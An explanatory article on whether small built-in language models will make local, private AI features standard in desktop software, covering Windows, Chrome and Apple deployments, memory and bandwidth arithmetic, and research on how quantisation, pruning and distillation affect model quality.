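# Will small language models that run on the computer itself make local, private AI features standard in desktop software?

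## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The best-known ones power cloud assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on a company's servers, so each request travels to a data centre and the answer is sent back. A local model does the same kind of computation on the user's own computer, and it has to be small to fit there. Since 2024 Microsoft, Google and Apple have supplied small language models with Windows, the Chrome browser and macOS, where they summarise documents, rewrite sentences and help to spot scam websites. Discussions of "local AI" tend to conflate two open questions, whether features of this kind will become as ordinary in desktop software as the spell-checker and whether they will take over the work that people now give to cloud assistants.

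### One document, two routes

Suppose someone has a confidential contract of about 3,000 words open in Notepad, Windows' built-in plain text editor, and wants a summary. They select the text, press Ctrl+M and choose a short, medium or long version. The menu containing this command was called Copilot until Microsoft renamed it "Writing tools", leaving the features much as they were, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026). What happens to the contract next depends on the computer and on whether its owner pays for a subscription.

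On a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for Windows computers with a chip fast enough for its built-in models, the contract can stay on the machine. Notepad sends the selected text to a model stored on the disk, which runs on the computer's own chips, and shows the summary in its window. This option dates from September 2025. It needs no subscription, and subscribers can switch between a local and a cloud model, according to Microsoft's *Paint, Snipping Tool, and Notepad app updates begin rolling out* (2025). Windows Central's *Windows 11 Notepad will soon let you generate text* notes that it also works offline.

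The other route goes through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Notepad sends the selected text there, a model on the server summarizes it, and Azure sends the summary back. Microsoft says it keeps neither the text nor the summary after processing.

In Word, a request to the business assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot goes through more steps. Microsoft says Copilot first adds material from emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, a step the company calls grounding. Copilot then sends the expanded request to the model and returns the reply to Word. Encryption protects the data in transit, but a server has to decrypt the text before a model can work on it. Earlier Microsoft documentation says that requests go to the closest data centres in the region but can also go to other regions. Copilot keeps the exchange in the user's chat history until the user deletes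 it. So two Microsoft programs that both send text to the cloud differ in whether the company keeps it.

### How a model turns the contract into a summary

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted to improve its predictions. "Small" here means up to about 20 billion parameters in active use, and most built-in models have 2 to 4 billion. Phi Silica, the model that Microsoft first built into Windows, has 3.8 billion, and its successor, Aion Instruct, has 2.3 billion, according to *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026). The number of parameters matters because they all have to fit in the computer's memory while the model runs, alongside everything else the user has open. Quantisation, storing each number with fewer bits, reduces the memory needed. Apple measured one 8-billion-parameter model at 17.5 gigabytes with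 16 bits per parameter and 5.6 gigabytes with 4.

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run the models. These are called open-weight models. Other companies keep the weights on their servers and sell access. A built-in model doesn't have to be open-weight, because a company can put a model on a customer's disk without licensing it for any other use.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In many systems, one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*), so the 3,000-word contract is about 4,000 tokens. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Phi Silica accepts about 3,500 tokens of input, too few for the contract, so a program would have to cut it up and summarise the pieces. Aion Instruct accepts 32,000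 tokens, or about 24,000 words.

The model then produces its reply in two stages, each limited by a different part of the computer. In the first stage, it reads the prompt (the instruction plus the contract). It processes all the tokens in parallel, in large multiplications that use the same data many times, so the speed of arithmetic limits this stage. In the second stage, it writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again, and it uses them only once. The arithmetic units spend much of that time idle, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The speed of this stage therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory. Notepad users can see this stage as it happens, because summaries have appeared word by word since an update described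 in Microsoft's *Notepad update begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025).

Apple's comparison of two generations of MacBook Pro shows the difference between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Each laptop read a prompt of 4,096 tokens, about the length of the contract, and then wrote 128 more. The newer M5 chip adds circuits for the multiplications and has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 (153 gigabytes a second against 120). The wait for the first token was 3.3 to 4.1 times shorter on the M5, depending on the model, but writing was only 19 to 27% faster, about what the extra bandwidth would predict. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, though the modest gain in writing speed makes it seem less likely that Apple picked only flattering results. On the M5, a model with 14 billion parameters still took up to ten seconds to begin its answer.

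Ordinary processors have less bandwidth than that. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a modern desktop processor at about a trillion arithmetic operations a second, against 50 gigabytes a second from main memory. The processor would need to perform some 20 operations on every byte it loads to be fully used, and generating text one token at a time requires only about a fifth of that. As a rough estimate, the processor can read a 5-gigabyte model from memory at most ten times a second. Each pass produces one token, so the limit is ten tokens, or seven or eight words, a second, which is faster than most people read.

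Three kinds of processor can do this work. The CPU is the general-purpose processor in every computer. The GPU, originally designed for graphics, does many simple calculations at once, and gaming PCs have powerful ones with their own fast memory. The NPU, or neural processing unit, is a newer chip that runs AI models at low power, which suits a laptop on battery. Manufacturers rate NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and a Copilot+ PC needs at least 40. Because TOPS measures arithmetic speed, it is a better guide to how quickly a computer can read the contract than to how quickly it can write the summary.

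### Three claims

"Local AI will become standard" can mean at least three things. Each can be stated as a claim about a given date, so readers can check it for December 2026 and again for, say, 2030.

Presence is the claim that most desktop computers in use have a built-in model, meaning a local model that comes with the operating system or browser and that many programs can share. Desktop computers include laptops but not phones or tablets. "In use" refers to the installed base, which is older on average than the computers now on sale. A computer counts if the model is on its disk or if the system will download it when a program first requests it. This test is a little generous, but model files come and go, so counting only those already on disk would be unreliable. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome tests the graphics processor, then downloads a version with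 roughly 2 or 4 billion parameters, or none if the hardware falls short, and deletes the model when disk space runs low. The reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found the file on one Mac but not on another, then saw it appear on a laptop shortly after a browser update.

The Default claim is that the most used programs run the common AI features locally for a user who has changed no settings and bought nothing extra. These features are summarising, rewriting, dictation, search, and sorting things such as mail or photos. We can check this by seeing whether content leaves the machine in the most used programs that offer any of these features. Unplugging the network is a decent first test but not a sufficient one, because a program may prefer the server and use a local model only when the server is unavailable. The result can also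 depend on the hardware. For example, Notepad passes for a non-subscriber with a Copilot+ PC, but it can't pass on a computer that cannot run the local model.

Displacement is the claim that local models handle most of what people now ask cloud assistants. Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, had software classify about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, which handled roughly 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas), seeking information, and writing. Programming made up 4.2%. Displacement holds if local models answer more than half of such requests well enough that people stop sending them elsewhere. It would not hold if people kept typing their questions into ChatGPT out of habit, even if a local model could answer most of them.

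The word "now" also needs a definition. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people bring a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time, so a local model that could handle the requests of 2025 might not handle those of 2028. Defining "now" as the present mix of requests makes the claim checkable and somewhat easier to satisfy. OpenAI keeps publishing data on this mix, with a sample that runs to September 2026. But the data cover only individuals' accounts at one company, and the mix is different elsewhere. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of work-related conversations with Claude concern computer programming. Counting messages also gives a question about a recipe the same weight as a request that starts an hour of programming.

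Presence can hold without Default, and Chrome already comes close to showing this. CyberInsider reported in May 2026 that Chrome's prominent "AI Mode" sends queries to Google's servers even on computers that have the local model. The case of "Help me write", a Chrome feature that drafts text for web forms, is less clear. According to Google's *Get started with Help me write in Chrome*, Chrome sends Google the user's text along with the content and address of the page, and people may review some of the data. But Engadget listed the feature among those that use the local model. When published accounts conflict like this, an ordinary user has little chance of telling whether their text stayed on the computer.

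Default can likewise hold without Displacement. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT sample were for changes to text the user supplied, and a local Rewrite button could plausibly handle many of those. But almost half of all messages were requests for guidance or information, and local summarising would not replace these even if every word processor offered it.

The later claims don't strictly depend on the earlier ones, though, because a program can bring its own model instead of relying on a built-in one. Microsoft's *Foundry Local is now Generally Available* (2026) describes a toolkit for this, which downloads an open-weight model on first run and uses the GPU or NPU if there is one and the CPU if not. In principle, Default could come true on computers with no built-in model, but this would waste storage because each program would keep its own few gigabytes.

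### Local and private

A local feature runs on the user's own computer. Privacy depends on who can learn what was in the text the feature processes, so a program can be local without being private, or private without being local.

A local model doesn't guarantee privacy. If a web page uses Chrome's built-in model to summarise what a visitor has typed, the page already has the text, and the model doesn't stop it from sending that text to the page's owner. The visitor may not know that a model ran, because any website with a secure connection can use it without asking, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* by TrendAI, a security company that sells protection against such things. Notepad is a milder case. In September 2025 people could use its local model without signing in, but by that November Microsoft required a Microsoft account for all three writing features. The text still stays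 on the machine, but people may no longer be using the feature anonymously.

A server can also offer a good deal of privacy. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle requests too hard for the device, to store no requests and to keep even Apple from reading them. For the person with the contract, they might be safer than a local feature in a program that backs up every document to someone else's server.

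### From hobby to built-in feature

Hobbyists were the first to adopt local models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers, and copies soon circulated freely. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smaller models on a MacBook but required some familiarity with the command line. By October 2026, Hunt (2026) reported in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI* getting a local model working on a Windows laptop in about five minutes.

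In 2024 the large companies began to supply models themselves. Google says it began offering Gemini Nano, the small model in Chrome, that year. Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs in May, with chips rated at more than 40 trillion operations a second (McKay, *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica*). By December, Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) described Phi Silica as part of Windows on those machines, starting with ones that use Qualcomm's Snapdragon X processors. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June and brought it to Macs in October, with a local model for lighter requests and Private Cloud Compute for heavier ones.

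The following year, the companies let other developers' software use these models. Apple announced in June 2025 that outside developers could call its local model, and the feature arrived with macOS 26 that September. On Windows, programs can reach Phi Silica through a standard interface. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* explains that the company updates the model through Windows Update, as it does other components. Microsoft described an early demonstration, a PDF reader from the firm Teknikos that interprets documents without a server.

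More recently, Microsoft has extended Phi Silica to some PCs outside the Copilot+ range, according to its *Phi Silica transparency note*. For its Edge browser, it previewed a version of Aion that works on weaker GPUs and CPUs, and it planned to release that version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, as Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported. In November 2026, Al-Joundi announced that Aion Instruct would replace Phi Silica in Windows, reaching testers late that month and, if the schedule holds, everyone else with a supported PC in late January 2027. Aion Instruct has 1.5 billion fewer parameters than Phi Silica and can take in nine times as much text.

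## How small a capable model can be made: the arithmetic and the compression experiments

The amount of memory in a computer and the speed at which the processor can read it limit the size of built-in models, and both limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Compression eases both, since a model that takes up fewer bytes is also quicker to read. The practical question is how far developers can compress a model before its answers get noticeably worse.

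### What fits, and how fast it writes

The weights of a model take up

*bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters. Companies usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision the model takes up 16 GB, which is all the memory many laptops have. At 4 bits it takes up 4 GB.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, counted 20.4 GB in a nominally 4-bit file of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, where the formula gives 17.5 GB. A component for processing images accounts for 0.9 GB of the difference. Most of the rest comes from extra data that the compressed format needs and from some parts that stay at higher precision.

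For writing speed, the limit is

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight for every token, so it must read at least the full size of its weights from memory each time. With the 4-bit model's 4 GB of weights, the M4 chip's 120 GB/s allows at most 30 tokens a second, and the 546 GB/s of the fastest M4 Max allows about 136. With the 16-bit weights, the limits are 7.5 and 34. On the 50 GB/s desktop processor from the first section, the 4-bit model could reach about 12 tokens a second, and a 4-bit model the size of Aion Instruct (2.3 billion parameters) could reach 43. A company that wants one model to feel quick on ordinary PCs therefore has a good reason to stay near 2 or 3 billion parameters.

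These speeds are upper limits, and real programs can fall well short of them. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on the CPUs of a large server. One 4-bit version was 29% of the original's size, so it would have generated text 3.4 times as fast if reading memory were the only constraint. It was 1.6 times as fast, rising from 2.8 to 4.7 tokens a second.

Besides its weights, a running model keeps a key-value cache in memory. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses whenever the model generates a later token. The cache stores these lists so that the program doesn't have to recompute them each time. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and keeps 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer for each token, so each token adds 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at 16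 bits per number. The 4,000-token contract from the first section would need half a gigabyte of cache. At 32,768 tokens the cache reaches 4.3 GB, as much as the 4-bit weights.

The cache also slows text generation, because the processor has to read it along with the weights. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the weights limit the speed when a single user generates text, but that the cache becomes the limit in long texts. With 32,768 tokens of context, the maximum speed of the Llama example on the 120 GB/s chip drops from 30 tokens a second to about 14. Developers can store the cache at lower precision or design the model to need a smaller one. Apple (2025) did the latter in a model of about 3 billion parameters by letting layers share a cache.

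### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a small set of values. For example, four neighbouring weights might be 0.70, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.03. Four bits can represent sixteen integers, say −8 to 7. Dividing the largest weight by the largest integer gives a scale of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing every weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file holds those four integers and the scale. When the model runs, the processor multiplies each integer by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The errors are 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and with this method no error can exceed half the scale.

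Now suppose the first weight had been 2.80. The scale becomes 0.40, the last two weights both round to zero, and −0.32 becomes −0.40. One large weight makes the others less precise, so real formats divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. The oldest 4-bit format in llama.cpp uses blocks of 32 weights. Each block's 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5. Newer formats, which llama.cpp's users call K-quants, group the blocks into larger ones and compress the scales as well.

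Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing between the available values, which quadruples the average squared error, as Kurt explains. At 2 bits the integers run only from −2 to 1, so the scale in the first example would be 0.70, and every weight except the largest would become zero.

A rounding error in a weight does more damage when the model multiplies that weight by large inputs, but plain rounding ignores this. Early methods were designed to keep the rounded weights close to the originals. More recent methods are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original output, as measured on a sample of text (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, 2025).

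GPTQ and AWQ are the best-known methods of this second sort. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.13, are each multiplied by an input of 1 and must be rounded to multiples of 0.10. The correct output is 0.47, but simple rounding gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, which makes the output 0.04 too low, so it adds 0.04 to the second weight and rounds that to 0.2. The output is 0.5, and the error falls from 0.07 to 0.03. AWQ finds the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs. It scales these weights up by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the result unchanged but reduces the rounding error. Both methods work on an already trained model and need only a small sample of text.

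Quantisation-aware training takes more computation than compressing a finished model. During training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training program applies its corrections to a high-precision copy. Over many steps the weights move to values where rounding does little harm. Kumar and colleagues note that this method doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the multiplications still run at high precision, and that developers usually turn to it only when compressing the finished model has degraded it too much. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, Apple used it for the 2025 model, with 2 bits per weight and 4 bits for the table that translates tokens into numbers. Three billion parameters at 2 bits come to about 0.75 GB.

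Ternary models use even fewer bits per weight, because every weight is −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale. Three possible values carry about 1.58 bits of information, hence the name of the best-known example, Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T. Microsoft trained this 2-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, with ternary weights from the start. Its weights need about 0.4 GB in principle, and the processor can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions.

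Training this way may not be worth the trouble. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that converts existing models to ternary weights using 4 million tokens of text, a millionth of what BitNet needed. A converted Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached about 90% of BitNet's average score on four mathematics and coding tests, and one with 4 billion parameters beat BitNet by 9 points. The larger model, however, takes up twice as much memory as BitNet. For a laptop, the comparison that would matter is with a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up the same 0.8 GB. Smaller models also lost more in the conversion than larger ones.

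### One model at six sizes

Kurt's experiment is the cleanest test of how much performance a model loses to ordinary compression, because only the file format changes. He converted Llama 3.1 8B into thirteen compressed versions and ran each on the same five tests. The table shows the original and five of the versions, with file sizes calculated from the reductions he reports. GSM8K contains school math word problems, IFEval checks whether the model obeys instructions such as a length limit, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. The last column averages all five tests, including two others that cover common sense and resistance to popular falsehoods.

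| Nominal bits (format) | File size | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 16.1 GB | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| 8 (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 77.5 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| 5 (Q5_0) | 5.6 GB | 79.1 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| 4 (Q4_K_M) | 4.9 GB | 77.4 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 69.2 |
| 3 (Q3_K_M) | 4.0 GB | 73.2 | 77.2 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| 3 (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

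Compressing the model to about 5 GB barely lowers its scores on these tests. The 5-bit version's slight lead over the original is probably noise, as Kurt suggests. Below 5 GB, the losses appear first in multi-step arithmetic. The smaller of the two 3-bit versions saves 0.35 GB over the larger one but loses another five points on GSM8K, so the label "3-bit" alone is a poor guide to quality.

One model on five tests is limited evidence, but several experiments on other models also found that the damage becomes serious somewhere between 4 and 3 bits. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* and Kurt both found that the damage depends heavily on the compression method. The damage is also uneven, which Kurt's averages can hide. A model with 8 billion parameters is also two to four times the size of most built-in models.

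### Small models lose more

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 open-weight models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, using the files that people download. They tested each model at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. For each of 429 rare English words, they asked the model to write sentences containing the word and, separately, to define it.

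At 2.6 bits, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters that is available in that format lost between 20 and 67% of its correct definitions. Most still used the words in sentences. IBM's Granite 4.0 H 1B did so about as often as before, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84 to 48%. At full precision it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression it suggested the word might be a misspelling of "dire", and in another sentence it wrote of people taking "a dirge through Europe". The prose stays fluent, so a user would have no warning of this kind of failure.

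Smaller models generally lost more. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss was 67% at 1.5 billion parameters and 4% at 7 billion. Most models with 3 billion parameters or more lost less than 15%, but three files, with 3.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, failed completely, and one of them produced strings of digits. Singh and colleagues couldn't say whether the files were faulty or the models can't be compressed that far. At the usual 4-bit setting, two of the three models with under a billion parameters lost a significant number of definitions, and none of the larger models did.

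This is good news for built-in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters if they use 4 bits, but a reason for caution about compressing below 4 bits after training. It doesn't directly apply to Apple's 2-bit model, whose weights adapted to the rounding during training. Testing a model of that kind on rare words would be informative.

A plausible reason for the difference between model sizes is that rounding adds noise to a model's scores, and the model chooses between alternatives by small differences in those scores. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured this noise in reward models, which grade other models' answers. In the Qwen3 family, the noise from 4-bit rounding was 34% of the typical spread of scores at 0.6 billion parameters and 10% at 8 billion. The share of close calls it could plausibly overturn fell from 25% to 7%. Writing text differs from grading it, but both involve picking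 the highest score.

### Where else the losses concentrate

In a controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and about 0.7 after 4-bit quantisation. Because the weights had also shrunk to a quarter of their size, the compressed model still stored more knowledge per gigabyte. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits would therefore store more than a smaller one at 16. Compression seems to remove rare knowledge before common knowledge, though not always. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that compressed models first lost the facts that few other models could recall, but it rounded the intermediate results (activations) to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding only the weights. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Wu and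 colleagues in which three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones. They argue that this doesn't conflict with their own result, since their larger models held up too.

Compression can also harm models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer, because an early error can cause more errors later. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested one such model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 4 bits, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning stayed close to the original. At 3 bits, its accuracy fell, and on one benchmark even the better of two methods produced reasoning 32% longer. The accuracy of a model with 14 billion parameters fell by only 4% on average at 3 bits.

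The extra length matters because speed is a main reason to compress a model. Going from 4 to 3 bits lets the processor read the weights at most a third faster. If the model also writes about a third more tokens, the user waits just as long for a worse answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports longer reasoning at both 3 and 4 bits across mathematics, coding, science and tool-use tasks, even when the answer stayed correct. Quantisation-aware training did more to prevent this than changing the prompts or the sampling. At 2 bits the reasoning can fail to end. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports models falling into loops or hitting their length limit. The problem was mild in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and far more frequent in one with 8 billion.

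Compression to 4 bits can also cause more errors in programs that act for the user. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied models that call software tools, such as a customer-service system, and found 8 bits close to harmless. At 4 bits, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters invented non-existent tools more often than at 16 bits, though they were mostly the same ones. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found the same kind of increase when models recommended software packages to install. On questions from a programmers' forum, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters invented 41% of its package names at full precision and 43% at 8 bits. The rate rose much more sharply at 4 bits. This model isn't usable for the task at any precision, so the result is stronger evidence about very small models than about compression.

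Compression also causes smaller losses in a model's ability to tell similar items apart. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether a model could recall the latest of several values it had seen under the same label. The model gave an outdated value in 21.5% of trials at 16 bits, 23.2% at 8 bits and 24.6% at 4 bits. Such errors would be a nuisance in a long document that gives several versions of a date or price.

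Compression often reduces accuracy more in languages other than English. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested four recent models on exam questions in eight languages at 16 and 4 bits. The models have roughly 2 and 4 billion parameters, close to the size of the built-in models. Going from 16 to 4 bits lowered the average score by 3.6 points in English, 6.7 in Russian and 7.4 in Swahili. Results varied widely by model. Google's Gemma 4 E2B fell from 57.3 to 52.4% in English and from 35.9 to 30.4% in Swahili, a similar drop in points but a larger share of the Swahili score. The larger Gemma 4 E4B lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B lost 2.7 points in Arabic and none in English. Across all four models, scores fell about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics and about 3.7 in law.

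Some of the scores are too low for compression to be the main cause. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%, but Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi before compression. Soualhi also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used a compression method that needs no sample text. Either choice may have made the losses larger than they would be in a finished product.

The gap is wider at 3 bits. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tested models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding a small correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's parameters, reversed 70 to 83% of the rise in perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts. The corrections recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost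 accuracy on exam questions, so restoring a model's fluency doesn't necessarily restore its knowledge.

Large models seem to avoid this problem. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that compression harmed other languages no more than English in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but a model that size won't fit on most desktop computers. Benchmarks may also miss part of the harm. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which automatic tests in Japanese showed a loss of 1.7%, while people rating answers to realistic requests found a loss of 16%.

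Compression can change a model's safety behaviour, meaning mainly whether it refuses harmful requests. Some compressed models refuse more often than the original and some less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some formats, including GPTQ and AWQ, changed the refusal rate by as much as 57 points, while the popular Q4_K_M format never changed it by more than 3. In the paper's own experiments, none of the 8-bit versions showed a detectable change, but some 4-bit versions of two models with about 3 billion parameters did. A developer who compresses a model would be wise to repeat the safety tests on the compressed file, which takes little compute compared with training.

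### Do heavily trained models compress badly?

A well-known worry is that compression will stop working as small models improve. Developers now train small models on far more text than was once considered efficient, because the extra training lets a small model match a bigger one while using less computing power to run. Kumar and colleagues put the older rule of thumb at about 20 training tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B at about 2,000. If each parameter has to store more information, rounding it might lose more.

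"Scaling Laws for Precision" reports experiments on 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. The models trained at high precision were then compressed with GPTQ, which stores their weights in fewer bits. The resulting loss of quality grew with the amount of training text, shrank with the number of parameters, and rose exponentially as bits were removed. It roughly followed a power of the ratio of tokens to parameters. The paper concludes that for any model there is a point beyond which more training makes the compressed version worse, even though the uncompressed one keeps improving.

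Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the cause is instead the learning rate, which is the size of the steps training takes when it adjusts the weights. It usually falls towards the end of training. They compressed hundreds of intermediate snapshots of six open model families. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained for trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and its compression error barely changed for most of that time. The error rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

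They then trained their own models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at different points. All of these models ended with a similar compression error, regardless of the amount of text. When they repeated the earlier experiment with its original learning-rate schedule, they got the same result as before. When they instead held the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the error grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and not at all in one with 160 million. They attribute the growth in error to smaller steps, which let training settle into a narrow valley where any change to the weights, including rounding, raises the error steeply.

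The claim that more text in itself makes models fragile therefore looks wrong, or at least much weaker than it first seemed. But the finished model is still more fragile than the unfinished one, and companies ship finished models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found two simple remedies, which are raising the learning rate and averaging the weights from several points in training. Averaging helped in the OLMo 2 models, and the released version of SmolLM3, an average of two other versions, compresses better than either of them. The controlled experiments used models far smaller than anything Microsoft or Apple would ship, but the larger open models show the same pattern.

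Very small models still compress poorly. Kumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training text, larger models lose less quality when compressed, and the tests on real models above showed the same. A model's size predicts this loss better than its amount of training does.

### Fewer weights instead of smaller ones

Another way to shrink a model is to give it fewer parameters, and distillation is the usual way to make the smaller model good. A model in training normally learns from the word that actually came next, such as "March" after "the contract expires in". In distillation, the small model learns from a larger model's probabilities for every possible next word, with most of the months ranked high and "Paris" near the bottom. These probabilities carry more information than the one word. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple's newest local models learned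 in this way from unspecified Gemini models.

Pruning removes parameters from a trained model, often whole rows and columns of its matrices so that the remaining ones still multiply efficiently. On its own, it is much riskier than quantisation. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Removing 75% of the weights reduced accuracy by up to 48%, while quantising from 16 bits to 4, which also removes 75% of the bytes, reduced it by at most 5.6%. Developers who prune therefore usually train the model further afterwards, often with distillation.

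Even then, a small model can hold only a fixed amount, and its developer has to decide what to leave out before knowing what the user will ask. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Apple, 2025) describes a system that instead keeps the whole large model and prunes it separately for each prompt.

A separate small model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt and scores each row and column in the large model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. The system keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed size, such as 3 billion of 9 billion parameters, and assembles them into an ordinary small model that writes the whole answer. To train the system, Hou and colleagues divided ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the weights for predicting the next one, adjusting both models together. They then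 continued training on several million examples of instructions and answers.

| Model | Coding (average) | MATH | MMLU | Planning tool use | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 billion | 34.3 | 31.8 | 61.8 | 25.2 | 77.8 |
| Pruned once and distilled, 3 billion | 37.7 | 32.7 | 62.8 | 17.5 | 80.8 |
| Pruned for each prompt, 3 of 9 billion | 42.0 | 36.7 | 65.5 | 45.4 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary, 9 billion | 44.2 | 37.3 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 81.7 |

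MATH is a set of competition problems, and the IFEval column counts only prompts where the model obeyed every instruction. Pruning for each prompt, which also leaves 3 billion parameters active, closes most of the gap between the ordinary 3-billion model and the 9-billion model in coding, mathematics and tool planning. It helps little with following instructions, where the model that Hou and colleagues pruned once and distilled did better. This makes sense if specialised knowledge sits in different weights for different subjects, while following instructions uses much the same weights every time. The system's choice of weights fits this explanation, since it used many of the same weights for computer science questions and programming tasks, and others for history and law. The ordinary 3-billion model was trained on 9 trillion tokens and the other systems on 5 trillion, so the comparison doesn't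 favour the new method.

Choosing and loading the weights took about 0.1 seconds per prompt. The first token appeared after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 0.85 for the 9-billion one. Hou and colleagues measured these times on GPUs, but a laptop that has to load the weights from its storage drive would take longer.

### Twenty billion parameters on the drive

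Apple's largest local model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, uses this technique. It has 20 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the standard AFM 3 Core. The whole model is kept in the computer's flash storage, and only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active in memory, depending on the task. Apple hasn't published the number of bits per weight. At an assumed 4 bits, the model would take up 10 GB of storage and 0.5 to 2 GB of memory. At 2 bits, as in the 2025 model, those sizes would halve. An ordinary 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would need the full 10 GB in memory, and the 120 GB/s chip could generate at most 12 tokens a second with it. With only 4 billion parameters active, the maximum would be 60 tokens a second.

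Other companies already use sparse activation in mixture-of-experts models. These divide the feed-forward part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The processor reads far less data because it fetches only the chosen experts, but every expert has to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

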